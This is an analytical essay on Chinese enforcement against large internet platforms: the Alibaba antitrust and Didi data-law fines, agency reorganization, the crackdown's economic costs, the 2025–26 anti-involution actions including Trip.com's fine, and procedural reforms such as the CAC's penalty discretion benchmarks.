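SAMR then found that Alibaba dominated this market. In 2019, Alibaba earned 71.17% of the service revenue of China's ten main retail platforms and handled 61.83% of online retail sales by value. The Anti-Monopoly Law presumes that a company with at least half the market is dominant. Pekingnology points out that Alibaba's share of revenue had fallen from 86.07% in 2015. This counts against the claim that rivals could do little to restrain the company, but 71% is still very high. SAMR also argued that merchants could not easily leave because they would lose their regular customers, reviews and sales data.

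SAMR next had to show abuse. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* describes how Alibaba used written and verbal agreements to get merchants to sell or promote their goods only on its own sites. Alibaba monitored merchants' activity on other platforms. To punish those who broke the agreements, it ranked their goods lower in search results or kept them out of sales promotions. SAMR concluded that this reduced competition between platforms and between merchants, and left consumers with less choice.

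The calculation of the fine is simple. Alibaba's sales in China in 2019, the last full year before the investigation, were 455.712 billion yuan, and SAMR fined it 4% of that:

455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan.

Article 47 of the law as it then stood required a fine of between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales, so SAMR could have fined Alibaba anywhere from 4.557 billion to 45.571 billion yuan. Mondaq's *Alibaba fined 18.2 billion yuan for monopoly* explains that SAMR considered the nature, extent and duration of the violation, as Article 49 requires. These factors don't determine a particular percentage, however, so other platforms could learn from the decision which conduct was prohibited but could not predict the fine for it.

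Alibaba's fine was about three times the previous Chinese antitrust record, 6.088 billion yuan in 2015, according to the law firm Han Kun. The company's executives said it would not seriously affect the business.

### The guidance letter and Alibaba's waiver

SAMR also sent Alibaba a guidance letter with 16 instructions. Some were clearly connected to the case, such as setting up an antitrust compliance system, but others went well beyond it. SAMR told Alibaba to make its search algorithms neutral, protect personal information, open its services to other platforms, support small businesses and promote innovation. Alibaba had to submit a plan by April 30 and report on its own compliance every year for three years. The case combined a reasoned decision on one violation with demands about conduct that SAMR had not investigated and did not have to prove. SAMR evaluated the results on August 30,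 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation Investigation into Alibaba Group*.

Alibaba had good formal opportunities to defend itself. SAMR presented its charges on April 6 and told the company it could respond and request a hearing. Alibaba waived these rights, and SAMR issued its decision on April 10. The company then had 60 days to appeal but publicly accepted the fine, as JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021) reported.

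Alibaba may have thought the evidence was too strong to dispute. It may also have thought that it could not win, or that winning would be worse than paying the fine, because the central bank was deciding Ant's future at the same time. In any case, no hearing officer or judge tested SAMR's reasoning, so the quality of the decision depended on SAMR's own standards.

Regulators quickly used the case to put pressure on others. On April 13, SAMR, the CAC and the tax administration called in 34 technology companies and urged them to comply with antitrust law. Antitrust fines for 2021 came to 23.6 billion yuan, about 52 times the 450 million yuan of 2020, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba, Meituan paid the bulk of China's US$3 billion antitrust fines* (2022). Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan paid 92% of this. The rest, nearly 1.9 billion yuan, was still about four times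 the 2020 total, so fines rose sharply even without these two cases.

### Didi and the cybersecurity review

Didi listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021, although officials had reportedly warned it to wait. Two days later, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company. The regulator soon stopped Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from app stores, but existing customers could still order rides. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022.

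On July 21, 2022, after an investigation of nearly 13 months, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. The official announcement is only two short paragraphs long. Most of what is known about the case comes from an unnamed official's answers to journalists' questions, which the CAC also published. Both documents are in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022).

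The official listed 16 violations. Didi had collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, 107 million items of facial recognition data, and 8.3 billion items from users' clipboards and lists of installed apps. It had stored drivers' identity numbers unencrypted and repeatedly asked for telephone permissions it did not need. In total, Didi had illegally handled 64.709 billion pieces of personal information.

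That total is somewhat misleading because 53.976 billion of the items, or 83%, came from analyzing where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them. A ride-hailing company has to know where its customers want to go, so this was probably less intrusive than the violations with smaller counts, such as copying passengers' screenshots.

The official also said that Didi had handled data in ways that seriously affected national security, had ignored clear instructions and had pretended to comply. The CAC withheld the details of these allegations on national security grounds. The CAC never mentioned Didi's New York listing, although the review had begun two days after the listing.

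### What Didi's rivals could not learn

The CAC must have relied on the Personal Information Protection Law to impose a fine this large. The fine was more than 4% of Didi's annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022), and the law allows up to 5%. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), the lawyer Mingli Shi notes that the caps in the other two laws the CAC cited, on cybersecurity and data security, are much lower. A case that began as a national security review therefore ended with a fine mainly for privacy violations, and the CAC did not explain the change.

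Shi also objects that the CAC applied the privacy law retroactively. The violations began in June 2015, and the law took effect in November 2021. China's general penalty statute requires agencies to apply the law that was in force when the violation happened, unless a newer one is more lenient. In the CAC's defense, its official said the violations were still going on, so the new law covered roughly the last eight and a half months of them. But the official also cited the full seven years and all 64.7 billion items as reasons for a severe penalty, without saying how much of this happened after the law took effect.

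Shi also argues that the privacy law gives the CAC a coordinating role and leaves enforcement to government ministries, but the CAC signed the decision alone.

Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, made a more practical criticism in the same forum. The CAC promised to educate other companies by publicizing typical cases, but it did not explain how it had calculated the fine or which legal process it had followed. The official described the penalty as "special and different from regular administrative punishment". Horsley contrasted this with the detailed Alibaba decision and pointed out that there could be further, unannounced punishments.

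The CAC said that it had fully heard Didi's views, but did not say whether Didi had asked for a hearing. Didi's app did not return to the app stores until January 2023, half a year after the fine. The 18-month halt to new registrations may have been a harsher sanction than the fine for a company that needs new customers, and the CAC imposed it before establishing any violation.

The three cases compare as follows:

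| | Ant | Alibaba | Didi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Concern about lending, then Ma's speech | Leadership's call for antitrust enforcement, after years of complaints | New York listing, reportedly against official advice |
| Legal basis | Listing rules for the halt, financial laws for the fine | Anti-Monopoly Law, Articles 17, 47 and 49 | Cybersecurity review, then three data laws |
| Time taken | 10 days from speech to halt, 32 months from halt to fine | 107 days from raid to fine | 2 days from listing to review, nearly 13 months from review to fine |
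| Reasons given | One paragraph for the halt, later a list of faults | Detailed published decision | Brief announcement and an interview, with part kept secret |
| Chance to contest | Little before the halt; accepted the fine | Waived a hearing; could appeal within 60 days | CAC said it heard Didi's views but published no record |

### The reorganization of 2018

One explanation for these differences is that China had reorganized its regulators in March 2018, but to a different degree in each area. On this view, a regulator is more centralized if fewer agencies have to agree before it can act, it can make its own decisions, and it is closer to the party.

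Financial regulation remained the least centralized. The government merged the banking and insurance regulators and gave the central bank more power to write rules, but the securities regulator stayed separate. A committee under a vice premier was supposed to coordinate them. This division of authority could explain why one regulator approved Ant's offering and others stopped it at the last minute.

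Three agencies had previously divided antitrust work. One handled price cases, another handled mergers, and a third, with a team of about a dozen people, handled most other abuses. The government combined them in the new SAMR, where many of the leading positions went to officials from the third agency, which had a tradition of following procedures carefully. SAMR could now decide antitrust cases without the agreement of rival agencies, but it was still an ordinary government body with superiors and legal duties of disclosure. According to this explanation, that is why the Alibaba case was the most rule-based of the three.

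Data security became the most centralized area of regulation. The party upgraded its leading group on cyberspace to a permanent commission under Xi Jinping, with the CAC as its office. The CAC could write the rules, enforce them and act without waiting for other ministries. As a party body, it had less obligation to explain its decisions, which would explain why the Didi case was swift but sometimes arbitrary.

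This explanation is right on several points. SAMR could hardly have produced the Alibaba decision with a dozen people, and the CAC's position in the party helps explain how it could publish so little. The explanation also fits the working conditions of drivers and couriers, an area where there was no such reform. Responsibility stayed divided among many agencies, and the leadership's signals on the subject led to little enforcement.

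But three cases are too few to support a theory in which both too little and too much centralization cause trouble. If the outcomes of the Alibaba and Didi cases had been reversed, one could as easily have argued that more centralization makes enforcement more orderly. The cases also differ in ways besides centralization. Antitrust law requires an agency to define a market and prove dominance, which almost forces it to write a long decision. Ant's shares were about to start trading, so officials who wanted to stop the sale had no time for an investigation. Governments elsewhere also keep parts of national security cases secret.

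The CAC opened its review of Didi within two days but then took more than three times as long as SAMR to reach a fine, so data enforcement was not really faster either. Centralization may have made it easier for the CAC to impose restrictions before establishing the facts.

### Signals from the top and rivalry between agencies

The reorganization also cannot explain why the crackdown began when it did. SAMR had existed for more than two and a half years before it raided Alibaba, and merchants had complained about the same practice throughout. Then, in the last weeks of 2020, events followed in quick succession. The Politburo and the economic conference called for action against monopolies, SAMR opened its case, and the financial regulators cited both meetings when they summoned Ant. The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau's annual report on antitrust enforcement, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, presents the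 work of 2021 as carrying out the leadership's strategic decision.

This supports Zhang's model of swings between laxity and harshness. The timing is stronger evidence than the official language, because Chinese agencies credit the leadership for nearly everything they do, including routine work.

However, the leadership's signals don't explain why the three cases took different forms. Xi and the Politburo had authority over all three regulators, but only SAMR published a full decision.

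Rivalry between agencies also explains part of the crackdown. In handling Ant's offering, the central bank wanted to contain financial risk, while the securities regulator wanted to build confidence in the stock market. The CAC used the Didi affair to claim a role in approving foreign listings, and issued rules on this without the joint process that existing law required. Zhang observes that regulators were among the biggest winners of the crackdown because they gained power and prestige. In November 2021, for example, the government raised the rank of SAMR's antitrust division, and the division's staff grew by a quarter the following year.

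An agency that hopes to gain powers in this way has a reason to act quickly and visibly, which helps explain why so many cases came at once. But rivalry alone would not make one agency careful about evidence and another secretive. Most plausibly, the leadership decided when enforcement would become strict, rivalry encouraged several agencies to join in, and each agency then worked as its law, staff and position in the party allowed. The 2018 reorganization is a good explanation only for the differences in how the agencies worked.

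A better test would compare cases within one agency. If SAMR writes careful decisions in both politically sensitive and ordinary cases, its structure and the law it enforces probably matter. If the CAC publishes detailed reasons in cases unrelated to national security, secrecy explains more about the Didi case than centralization does.

### Whether it was a tech crackdown

Rogier Creemers, who teaches Chinese studies at Leiden University, rejects the term "tech crackdown". In the DigiChina forum of early 2023, he argued that the measures left robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology and corporate software almost untouched, and so were not about technology in general. Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the year the measures were most intense.

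Creemers also thinks "crackdown" misdescribes the purpose and the result. Beijing considered the big platforms too important to leave alone, but it did not want to get rid of them, and official documents kept stressing their role in development. "Crackdown" also suggests something temporary, whereas Creemers saw a permanent new approach to governing these companies and preferred the word "rectification". Creemers admits one exception, online tutoring, where the government required companies to become non-profits and so destroyed most of their business.

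Much of the crackdown had been visible in advance. China began drafting its privacy and data security laws in 2018. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an agenda for platforms that included many of the later measures. By then, online lending between individuals had collapsed and cost investors around 800 billion yuan, which made financial regulators nervous about companies like Ant.

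Creemers is right about the word "tech", and the list of unaffected industries is enough to show it. The venture capital figure is less convincing, because investors were putting record sums into technology companies around the world that year. The argument that there was advance warning only partly succeeds. A careful reader in 2019 could have predicted stricter rules for online finance, but not that an exchange would stop an approved offering two days before trading. Creemers concedes that the intensity may have been a surprise. The word "rectification" is also biased, since it is the regulators' term and implies that the companies were at fault.

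Other contributors doubted that the crackdown was a single event. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China described it as a collection of separate regulatory changes that officials grouped under a slogan, "disorderly capital", that appeared only after the first measures. A researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute wanted to distinguish censorship campaigns from market and data regulation, although they happened at the same time.

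The crackdown can still be called an enforcement campaign, and Creemers twice uses the word "campaign" for it, but the term fits some parts much better than others. It fits finance well. The leadership gave the order, regulators selected 14 large platform companies, and in January 2023 a senior official declared the work "basically complete". When they fined Ant that July, the regulators said they were moving from "centralised rectification" to "normalised supervision". Unlike MIIT in its app campaigns, they had never announced an end date, but they clearly distinguished this period from ordinary enforcement.

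Alibaba's case combined campaign and routine enforcement. The political order, the sudden jump in fines and the meeting with 34 companies are features of a campaign, but the decision itself could have come from an ordinary case, one that SAMR's predecessors might have brought in 2015.

Didi's case fits the campaign model least well. The CAC seems to have reacted to Didi's decision to list abroad, and there is no public sign of an earlier order to pursue a whole class of offenders. However, the CAC later reviewed other technology companies, and one of its officials said that punishing one case should serve as a warning to many. Didi's rivals could see that defying the CAC led to severe punishment, but they could learn much less about which uses of data would be punished the same way.

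## What the platform crackdown cost and what replaced it

The fines on Ant, Alibaba and Didi came to about 33 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion. Estimates of the crackdown's cost are far higher, and a common one is more than $1 trillion in lost market value.

### A trillion dollars in market value

The Strategist gives this figure in its interview with Angela Zhang but does not show how it was calculated. Such estimates usually take the peak value of a group of listed companies and subtract the value of the same companies at a later low. City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating big tech in China* puts the combined value of the five largest Chinese internet companies at $1.87 trillion in 2021. A 53% fall in the value of those five alone would be a loss of about $1 trillion.

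This method counts everything that happened between the two dates as an effect of the regulators' actions. In 2022 the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to over 4%. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits they expect many years from now, so technology shares fell around the world, and the Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value that year. Under a US law of December 2020, Chinese companies also risked removal from American stock exchanges unless American inspectors could check their auditors, and the inspectors did not get full access until 2022. Meanwhile, China's pandemic lockdowns were reducing consumer spending.

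In a hypothetical example, a Chinese platform's shares fall from 100 to 45 while those of similar foreign companies fall by 30%. World markets could then account for 30 of the 55 points lost. The other 25 would reflect the lockdowns and the risk of delisting as well as regulation.

Losses over a few days are better evidence because less else can change in that time. The $260 billion loss in *Beijing's new antitrust rules have cost Chinese tech giants $260 billion* (McGregor, 2020) covers the two days after SAMR published its draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020. TIME's *China's Tech Crackdown Drives $200 Billion Selloff* (2020) reported another large fall that December, after the action against Alibaba and Ant. But prices can recover, and Hong Kong's index of technology shares peaked in February 2021, after both sell-offs.

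An event study refines this approach by estimating how much a share price would normally have moved with the whole market, subtracting that from the actual change, and adding up the differences over several days. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one such study of the antitrust case against Alibaba, which found losses of between 8.62% and 18.18%, depending on the calculation. Alibaba was worth about $600 billion at the end of 2020, so losses of that size would be $52 billion to $109 billion.

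That estimate is large for one case, although far below a trillion, and it could be too low. If fear of the crackdown pulled down the whole Chinese market, an event study treats part of the damage as normal market movement. It also misses any effects investors recognized only gradually over the following months.

Investors seem to have reacted unusually strongly to Chinese rules. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) finds larger share-price reactions to antitrust legislation in China than in the United States and the European Union, and suggests that investors expected the Chinese authority to use more discretion. Zhang similarly argues that investors sell at any bad signal because they don't believe a Chinese company can resist the government. However, the Chinese rules may simply have threatened profits more than the American and European ones.

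A fall in market value is also not the same as a loss to the country. If Alibaba can no longer stop merchants from selling on rival sites, its shareholders lose some future profits, but merchants and shoppers may gain. Some of the fall could even mean that antitrust enforcement was working, though changes in investment and competition are better evidence of whether it was.

### Fewer start-ups and a shift in investment

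The most useful study of how the crackdown affected investment and new firms is *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues. It compares 41 industries affected by SAMR's platform guidelines with 127 others from 2020 to 2022. In the affected industries, they report, the monthly number of investments fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37%. Supporters of antitrust action against big platforms usually hope instead that it will give start-ups more room to grow.

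The Didi review, the new data laws and general alarm among investors also affected these industries in the same period, so the estimates probably describe the crackdown as a whole better than they describe the guidelines.

They may also exaggerate the loss to the economy. Suppose each group of industries starts with 100 investments a month, and investors then move ten of them from internet platforms to semiconductor companies. Investments in the first group fall by 10% and those in the second rise by 10%, so the comparison shows a gap of 20 percentage points, although the total hasn't changed. Some investment probably did shift in this way. Zhang says the crackdown let the state steer money into "hard tech", and that private and state-backed investors increasingly focused on it.

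Such a shift would also explain how venture investment in Chinese technology could reach a record in 2021, as Creemers pointed out, while investment in platforms fell. The record is good evidence that the crackdown didn't scare investors away from Chinese technology in general that year, but it is weak evidence about consumer internet companies.

Hiring figures suggest that those companies did suffer. In the DigiChina forum (2023), an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group cited data from Maimai, a Chinese professional network. New hiring at the top ride-hailing, e-commerce, gaming and social media companies was 50% lower in December 2021 than a year earlier. Technology companies elsewhere were hiring heavily at the time, so a global slump can't explain the fall.

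Overall, Zhang thinks the crackdown had few, if any, good results. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang said that Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share but competition had hardly changed. No new companies had appeared, and the new data rules were harder on small firms, which have less money to spend on compliance. In Zhang's view, the crackdown therefore entrenched the companies it targeted.

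Zhang thinks that regulators should have acted a decade earlier, when Alibaba and Tencent were buying up other companies. Many Chinese internet companies used an offshore structure to get around limits on foreign ownership. Officials weren't sure the structure was legal, and they avoided the question by not reviewing mergers that involved it. By 2020 the big platforms had become so powerful that even a record fine was unlikely to create new rivals.

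### The retreat of 2022 and the quiet years

The leadership began to ease the crackdown in 2022, as repeated lockdowns weakened the economy. That May, Vice Premier Liu He spoke in support of the platform economy at a meeting of the government's main political advisory body. ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?*, an exchange between specialists, took Liu's statements as a sign that the authorities did not want to depress financial markets unnecessarily. It also predicted that closer supervision would continue.

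The reversal was complete by December 2022, when the Central Economic Work Conference promised to help platform companies grow, hire more people and expand abroad. Two years earlier, it had called for an end to the "disorderly" expansion of capital. On January 3, 2023, the National People's Congress invited a professor to tell lawmakers that traditional ideas of monopoly were outdated and that stifling platforms would hold back the digital economy.

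Officials promised to replace the campaign with "normalized" supervision. In January 2023, a central bank official said the next steps were to finish the few remaining corrections, improve the regulatory system, and find ways to support platforms financially. The Rhodium analyst expected scrutiny to continue after the change, but with fewer record fines, surprise investigations and summonses.

The Peterson Institute specialist in the same forum pointed out that the official who called the work "basically complete" was responsible only for the platforms' financial businesses. The CAC and SAMR had made no such announcement, so the promise was narrower than the headlines suggested.

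The state also kept some influence inside companies through "golden shares", small stakes that can come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions. Several contributors to the forum saw them as a major extension of state control. Zhang was more cautious, telling The Wire China that the shares had so far applied only to social media companies, particularly short-video apps, and were mostly meant to control content.

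Regulators also became nervous. In December 2023 the gaming regulator published draft rules for video games, and the market reacted very badly. Zhang wrote that the agency had not expected this, because lawyers had already seen earlier drafts, and that it mainly wanted an accomplishment to report before year-end. Zhang concluded that agencies would now be reluctant to do anything investors might see as negative.

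That is a problem for normalized supervision, which needs regulators who will bring unwelcome cases when no campaign is under way. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) counts 369 monopoly cases from 2021 to 2025. But the leading travel platform, Trip.com, forced hotels into exclusive deals throughout the years after the crackdown, and SAMR did not open a case until January 2026.

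### A price war brings the regulators back

In February 2025 the retailer JD.com entered the restaurant delivery market, which Meituan dominated. A year later JD.com reported a market share of more than 15%, according to headlines on the news site DoNews, while Meituan kept over 60%. JD.com's gain is the best evidence against Zhang's view that the incumbents were entrenched. But JD.com was another of the five largest internet companies, so its gain doesn't show that a start-up could have done the same.

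JD.com's entry set off a subsidy war that also drew in Alibaba. CCTV's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) calculated from company accounts that the three platforms spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing in the last nine months of 2025, more than eight times Alibaba's record fine. Merchants had to pay for much of the discounting. In one promotion, the platform contributed at least 1 yuan if the merchant contributed 6, and at least 2 if the merchant contributed 8. In another case, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for a plate of dumplings listed at 18 yuan.

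Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone works harder and harder and nobody gets ahead. The Central Economic Work Conference of December 2025 made fighting it a priority for 2026. SAMR responded with 16 special actions and 39 expected outcomes in the first half of the year, according to 马 (2026), *7家平台被罚超35亿，市场监管总局上半年重拳整治“内卷式”竞争*.

On March 23, 2026, Beijing's market regulator and other city departments summoned 12 platforms, including JD.com, Meituan, Douyin and Ctrip, Trip.com's main Chinese service. Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes the violations officials made public. One platform had used software to set hotels' prices and interfered with the business of hotels that resisted. Others sold "acceleration packages" for train tickets that merely repackaged a free state service.

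The officials worked from a "negative list" of 49 practices in eight categories, which they had been testing on hotels and restaurants since October. A list like this is more useful to a company than the demands Ant received in 2020, because managers can check their company's own rules against it.

More actions followed, at first mostly against food sellers and then against almost every kind of platform:

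- By April, SAMR had imposed penalties of 3.597 billion yuan on seven platforms over "ghost" food sellers, which take orders online without a genuine license or kitchen. It also penalized the platforms' legal representatives and food safety directors personally, by 19.7 million yuan in total.
- On June 11, Beijing officials summoned five shopping platforms a week before a big sales festival. According to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026), Pinduoduo could not document the "10 billion yuan subsidy" it was advertising.
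- The same day, SAMR, the CAC and the railway regulator summoned seven sellers of train tickets.
- On June 17, SAMR published ten draft rules on food-delivery subsidies, which would ban platforms from forcing merchants to take part or making them sell below cost. The public could comment until July 17, as Yin (2026), in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, reported.
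- On September 19, state television reported that Beijing's market regulator was investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba and two travel companies, Tongcheng and Tujia, for suspected unfair competition (The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) carried the news).

The largest case was Trip.com's. On July 25, the regulator fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion in gains, a total of 5.179 billion, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). Trip.com also had to return 122 million yuan it had deducted from hotels' deposits.

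SAMR found two kinds of abuse going back to 2020. Trip.com offered its best hotels more prominent placement if they joined an exclusive tier, and barred them from working with rivals. It required lower-tier hotels to offer it the lowest price anywhere online. Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) explains that if a hotel charged less on another site, Trip.com's software automatically lowered the price. Hotels that disobeyed lost traffic, status or part of their deposit.

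### Steadier enforcement or another swing

Chinese officials and state media present all this as the normalized supervision they promised in 2023, but investors were less sure. Chen (2026), in *‘Not a crackdown’*, counted at least four regulatory announcements on June 11 and described the end of a low-key approach that had lasted since the 2021 crackdown. The economist Zhu Tian told Chen that this was not another crackdown, but that the worries were understandable because people still remembered 2021.

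The method has arguably improved. Meituan's purchase of Maiyatian, a service that connects merchants with several courier companies, was too small to require notification. But the two companies had a combined market share of over 50%, so the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) demanded notification anyway, the first time it had done so for a deal below the threshold in the platform sector. SAMR told Meituan its concerns, and Meituan offered commitments to address them. On September 18, SAMR held a public hearing, which it had not done in Alibaba's case, where competitors, merchants, couriers and academics presented evidence and argued about whether the commitments would work.

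SAMR also responded to complaints faster. JD.com complained about Alibaba's exclusive deals five years before SAMR raided Alibaba. Complaints about Trip.com arrived in large numbers in 2025, and SAMR opened its investigation the following January.

The timing of the cases still looks political. SAMR raided Alibaba days after a Central Economic Work Conference called for stronger antitrust enforcement, and it opened the Trip.com case about a month after another such conference made curbing involution a priority. In between, while the leadership wanted growth, Trip.com's conduct went unpunished for years. Zhang's model, in which regulation swings between laxity and harshness, would predict this pattern.

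Enforcement in 2026 changed mostly in how large the targets were and how publicly regulators dealt with them. SAMR and its local offices had closed 13 cases of monopoly agreements and abuse of dominance by July 2026, which is few compared with 369 over the previous five years, though the two totals cover somewhat different kinds of case.

Campaign and routine enforcement now run side by side, as Meituan's case shows. Within one year, the company received a summons and a fine over ghost sellers, waited for new rules on subsidies, went through a merger hearing, and came under investigation for unfair competition. Some of these procedures were careful, but a company facing all of them at once may not find its situation very predictable.

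The instructions can also conflict. In 2021 SAMR punished Alibaba for protecting itself from competition. In 2025 JD.com used low prices to challenge a dominant company, the kind of competition antitrust law is supposed to make possible, and regulators intervened because prices had become too low. They had good reasons, since merchants were paying for discounts they had not chosen. But a platform that wants to challenge a rival has to guess how large a subsidy can be before officials call it involution.

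Regulators have probably become more consistent in how they handle a case, but not yet in when they decide to bring one. The test will be whether the State Administration for Market Regulation still opens cases like Trip.com's when the leadership next needs the platforms to hire and invest. If it does, supervision will have become normal in practice as well as in name. The agency's plans for 2026 to 2030, which it presented on December 2, include special actions, routine monitoring, and a scale for setting antitrust penalties, which would fill a gap in the Alibaba decision.

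### What changed for good

The most lasting changes are in ownership and licensing. Ant can't undo its restructuring on its own, and neither can the tutoring companies that had to become non-profits. Platforms can no longer buy competitors without review. In the first half of 2026, for example, SAMR attached conditions to Tencent's purchase of the audio platform Ximalaya.

Forced exclusivity ("choose one of two") is harder to judge because nobody seems to have counted exclusive contracts before and after the crackdown. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has probably made the most open form of the practice less common with its decision against Alibaba. But Trip.com continued its own version for years afterwards, using both rewards and punishments. In China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026), experts said that scrutiny had moved beyond explicit exclusivity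 agreements to algorithms and contracts that can have similar effects. A draft compliance guide that SAMR explained in September 2026 still lists "choose one of two" among its eight risks, along with demands for the lowest price online.

Ant would need new permission to rebuild its old business, but a platform can bring back exclusivity by changing how it ranks sellers, much as a coal plant manager can switch off a scrubber.

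A correction can still last if outsiders can check it. Drivers for the freight platform Huolala, for example, would notice if it reversed its commission cut. SAMR summoned the company in September 2025 over its use of algorithms to push down drivers' pay, and Huolala cut its average commission from about 11% to 9%. SAMR estimates that this saves drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year.

Ghost food sellers are much harder for outsiders to see. On June 15, 2026, about two months after the national fines, Shenzhen officials carried out a citywide operation against them and found serious food-safety problems. The next day the officials summoned Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD.com, told them to check sellers' premises and licenses in person, and warned them to keep the problems from returning, as 每经网's *深圳市市场监督管理局集中约谈外卖平台* (2026) reported.

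## Legal reforms meant to make enforcement regular

Regular enforcement requires officials to follow rules themselves, whether or not Beijing has just ordered a campaign. Since 2021 China has adopted several laws and regulations to make them do so. Some set out how officials should decide on a penalty, and others require supervisors to monitor the officials.

### Leniency and an emergency clause

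The revised Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on penalties, took effect on July 15, 2021. It provides rights such as hearings and sets rules on leniency. Officials may not punish a minor violation that did no harm and that the company corrected promptly, as the lawyer Jihong Chen (2025) explains in the Chambers guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. They also may not punish a company that can prove it wasn't at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. But if a first violation had slight consequences and the company corrected it in time, officials can choose whether to punish it, and an official who needs results by the end of a campaign has little reason to be lenient.

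The Chambers guide also notes that Article 34 allows agencies to write discretion benchmarks, scales that tie the size of a penalty to the facts of the violation. Agencies must publish any benchmarks they write. Another article forbids linking fine revenue to evaluations of an agency or its staff, but it doesn't mention targets for the number of inspections or cases, which are more typical of campaigns.

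Article 49, which the legislature added during the COVID-19 pandemic, requires agencies to punish violations of emergency measures swiftly and heavily during a major epidemic or similar emergency. This wording is close to the usual slogan of Chinese anti-crime campaigns, which the legal scholar Sarah Biddulph translates as "striking hard and fast" in *Democratic Centralism and Administration in China* (2018). The clause is too narrow for the CAC to use against an app that collects too much data, but it puts the language of campaigns into the main statute for routine penalties.

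### Rules the CAC wrote for itself

The CAC released its own procedure rules on March 23, 2023. They have 58 articles and apply to both the central office and local ones, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023). Jamie Horsley, the Yale specialist who criticized the Didi decision, had compared the 2022 draft of these rules with the penalty law for DigiChina. The draft copied many of the law's protections but left out several others:

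- officials who investigated a case may not chair the hearing
- agencies normally have only two years to punish a violation
- agencies must publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact
- companies can claim compensation if unlawful enforcement harms them

These gaps matter more at the CAC than at most agencies, where the statute would apply anyway. The CAC answers to the Communist Party, not the State Council. Horsley concluded that it is technically not an administrative organ, and so does not appear to be bound by the parts of the statute it chose not to adopt. Those parts may still apply, however, because the statute also covers organizations that other laws authorize to impose penalties, and several laws name the CAC.

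On June 26, 2025, the CAC issued discretion benchmarks, which took effect on August 1. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025) lists their five levels of penalty: none, reduced, lenient, ordinary and severe. The People's Bank of China uses the same five levels in its own benchmark rules, where a reduced fine is below the legal minimum and a lenient one is toward the lower end of the legal range.

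Officials choose a level based on the violation's nature and consequences, the company's fault, and the social impact. Cooperation or a minor first offense counts in a company's favor. Repeat offenses, serious harm to network security or personal data, and serious violations of the rules protecting children count against it, according to the news site Huanqiu.

### From a data leak to a fine

Suppose a small video platform neglects its security and an attacker steals the phone numbers of 20,000 users. The company has a clean record, fixes the fault within a week and cooperates with the investigation.

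The local cyberspace office first looks up the range of fines in the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature amended this law on October 28, 2025, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2026 (available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The amendment raised the fine for an ordinary company whose neglect has harmed network security from 10,000–100,000 yuan to 50,000–500,000 yuan.

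The office then picks a level. The benchmarks include methods for calculating fines at each level, according to MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025). For simplicity, this example assumes that the office divides the range as SAMR has done for its own penalties since 2022, with lenient fines in the lowest 30% and severe fines in the highest 30%. The range is 450,000 yuan wide, so 30% of it is 135,000 yuan.

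| Level | Fine in yuan | Facts that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The fault was minor and nobody lost any data |
| Reduced | Below 50,000 | The company reported the leak before officials knew about it |
| Lenient | 50,000–185,000 | The company cooperated and limited the damage |
| Ordinary | 185,000–365,000 | Nothing counts strongly for or against the company |
| Severe | 365,000–500,000 | It was the company's second leak, or users suffered serious harm |

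The platform would probably get a lenient fine of perhaps 100,000 yuan. The office would also have to tell the company its reasons and the standard it applied. The CAC never explained how it calculated Didi's fine, so this would be an improvement.

However, the office makes the most important decision, which range of fines applies, before it gets to the five levels. If a company leaks a large amount of data, the amended law sets a much higher range of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. During a campaign against data leaks, officials might decide that 20,000 phone numbers is a large amount. Even a lenient fine would then be at least five times as high as before, although the officials had followed the scale exactly. They can also depart from the scale, with approval, if they think it would give an unfair result.

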